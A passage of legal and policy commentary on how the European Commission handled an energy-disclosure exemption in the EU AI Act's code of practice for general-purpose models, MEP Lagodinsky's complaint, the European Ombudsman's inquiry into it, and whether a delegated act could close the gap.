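The Commission's answer is partly convincing, because Article 56 gives it no power to rewrite a code. But the article does require it to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which seems to require looking at the duties one by one. Even if the Commission had to approve or reject the whole text, it could have written in its assessment that the exemption didn't release anyone from the Act. Signatories would then have known that they still had to provide an estimate.

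*EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 30 October that Lagodinsky had taken the matter to the European Ombudsman. He argued that the exemption violated the Act and made its transparency duties unenforceable. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened inquiry 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to address the energy rules themselves and to explain why it thought it couldn't assess individual parts of the Code. She wanted a first meeting by 20 March.

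She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to approve the Code by an implementing act, which Lagodinsky had suggested so that it would apply uniformly across the EU. He also wanted the Code amended, which was essential because approving the existing text would have given the exemption general validity and made the gap worse. Approving that text might also have been unlawful for the reason Ebers gave, since an implementing act can't remove a duty from the Act, just as it can't add one. In July 2026, while the inquiry was still open, the legislators abolished the power to approve the Code this way, so the question lost its practical importance.

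The European Ombudsman announced the outcome on 8 October 2026, more than 14 months after Lagodinsky first raised the problem. It was an encouragement to the Commission, which does not appear to have changed the exemption since then. A small association would be unlikely to get further than Lagodinsky, a member of the Parliament who knew the Act well.

The exemption doesn't change the law, so a signatory that leaves out its energy figure could still be in breach of Article 53. But the Commission would have trouble fining a company for following a form that it had declared adequate.

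The Commission could also close the gap through a delegated act. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows it to use one to set methods for measuring and calculating a model's energy use. If there were an official method for estimating consumption from computing time, few providers could claim that an estimate was impossible. The Parliament could veto such an act, a power it did not have over the Code.
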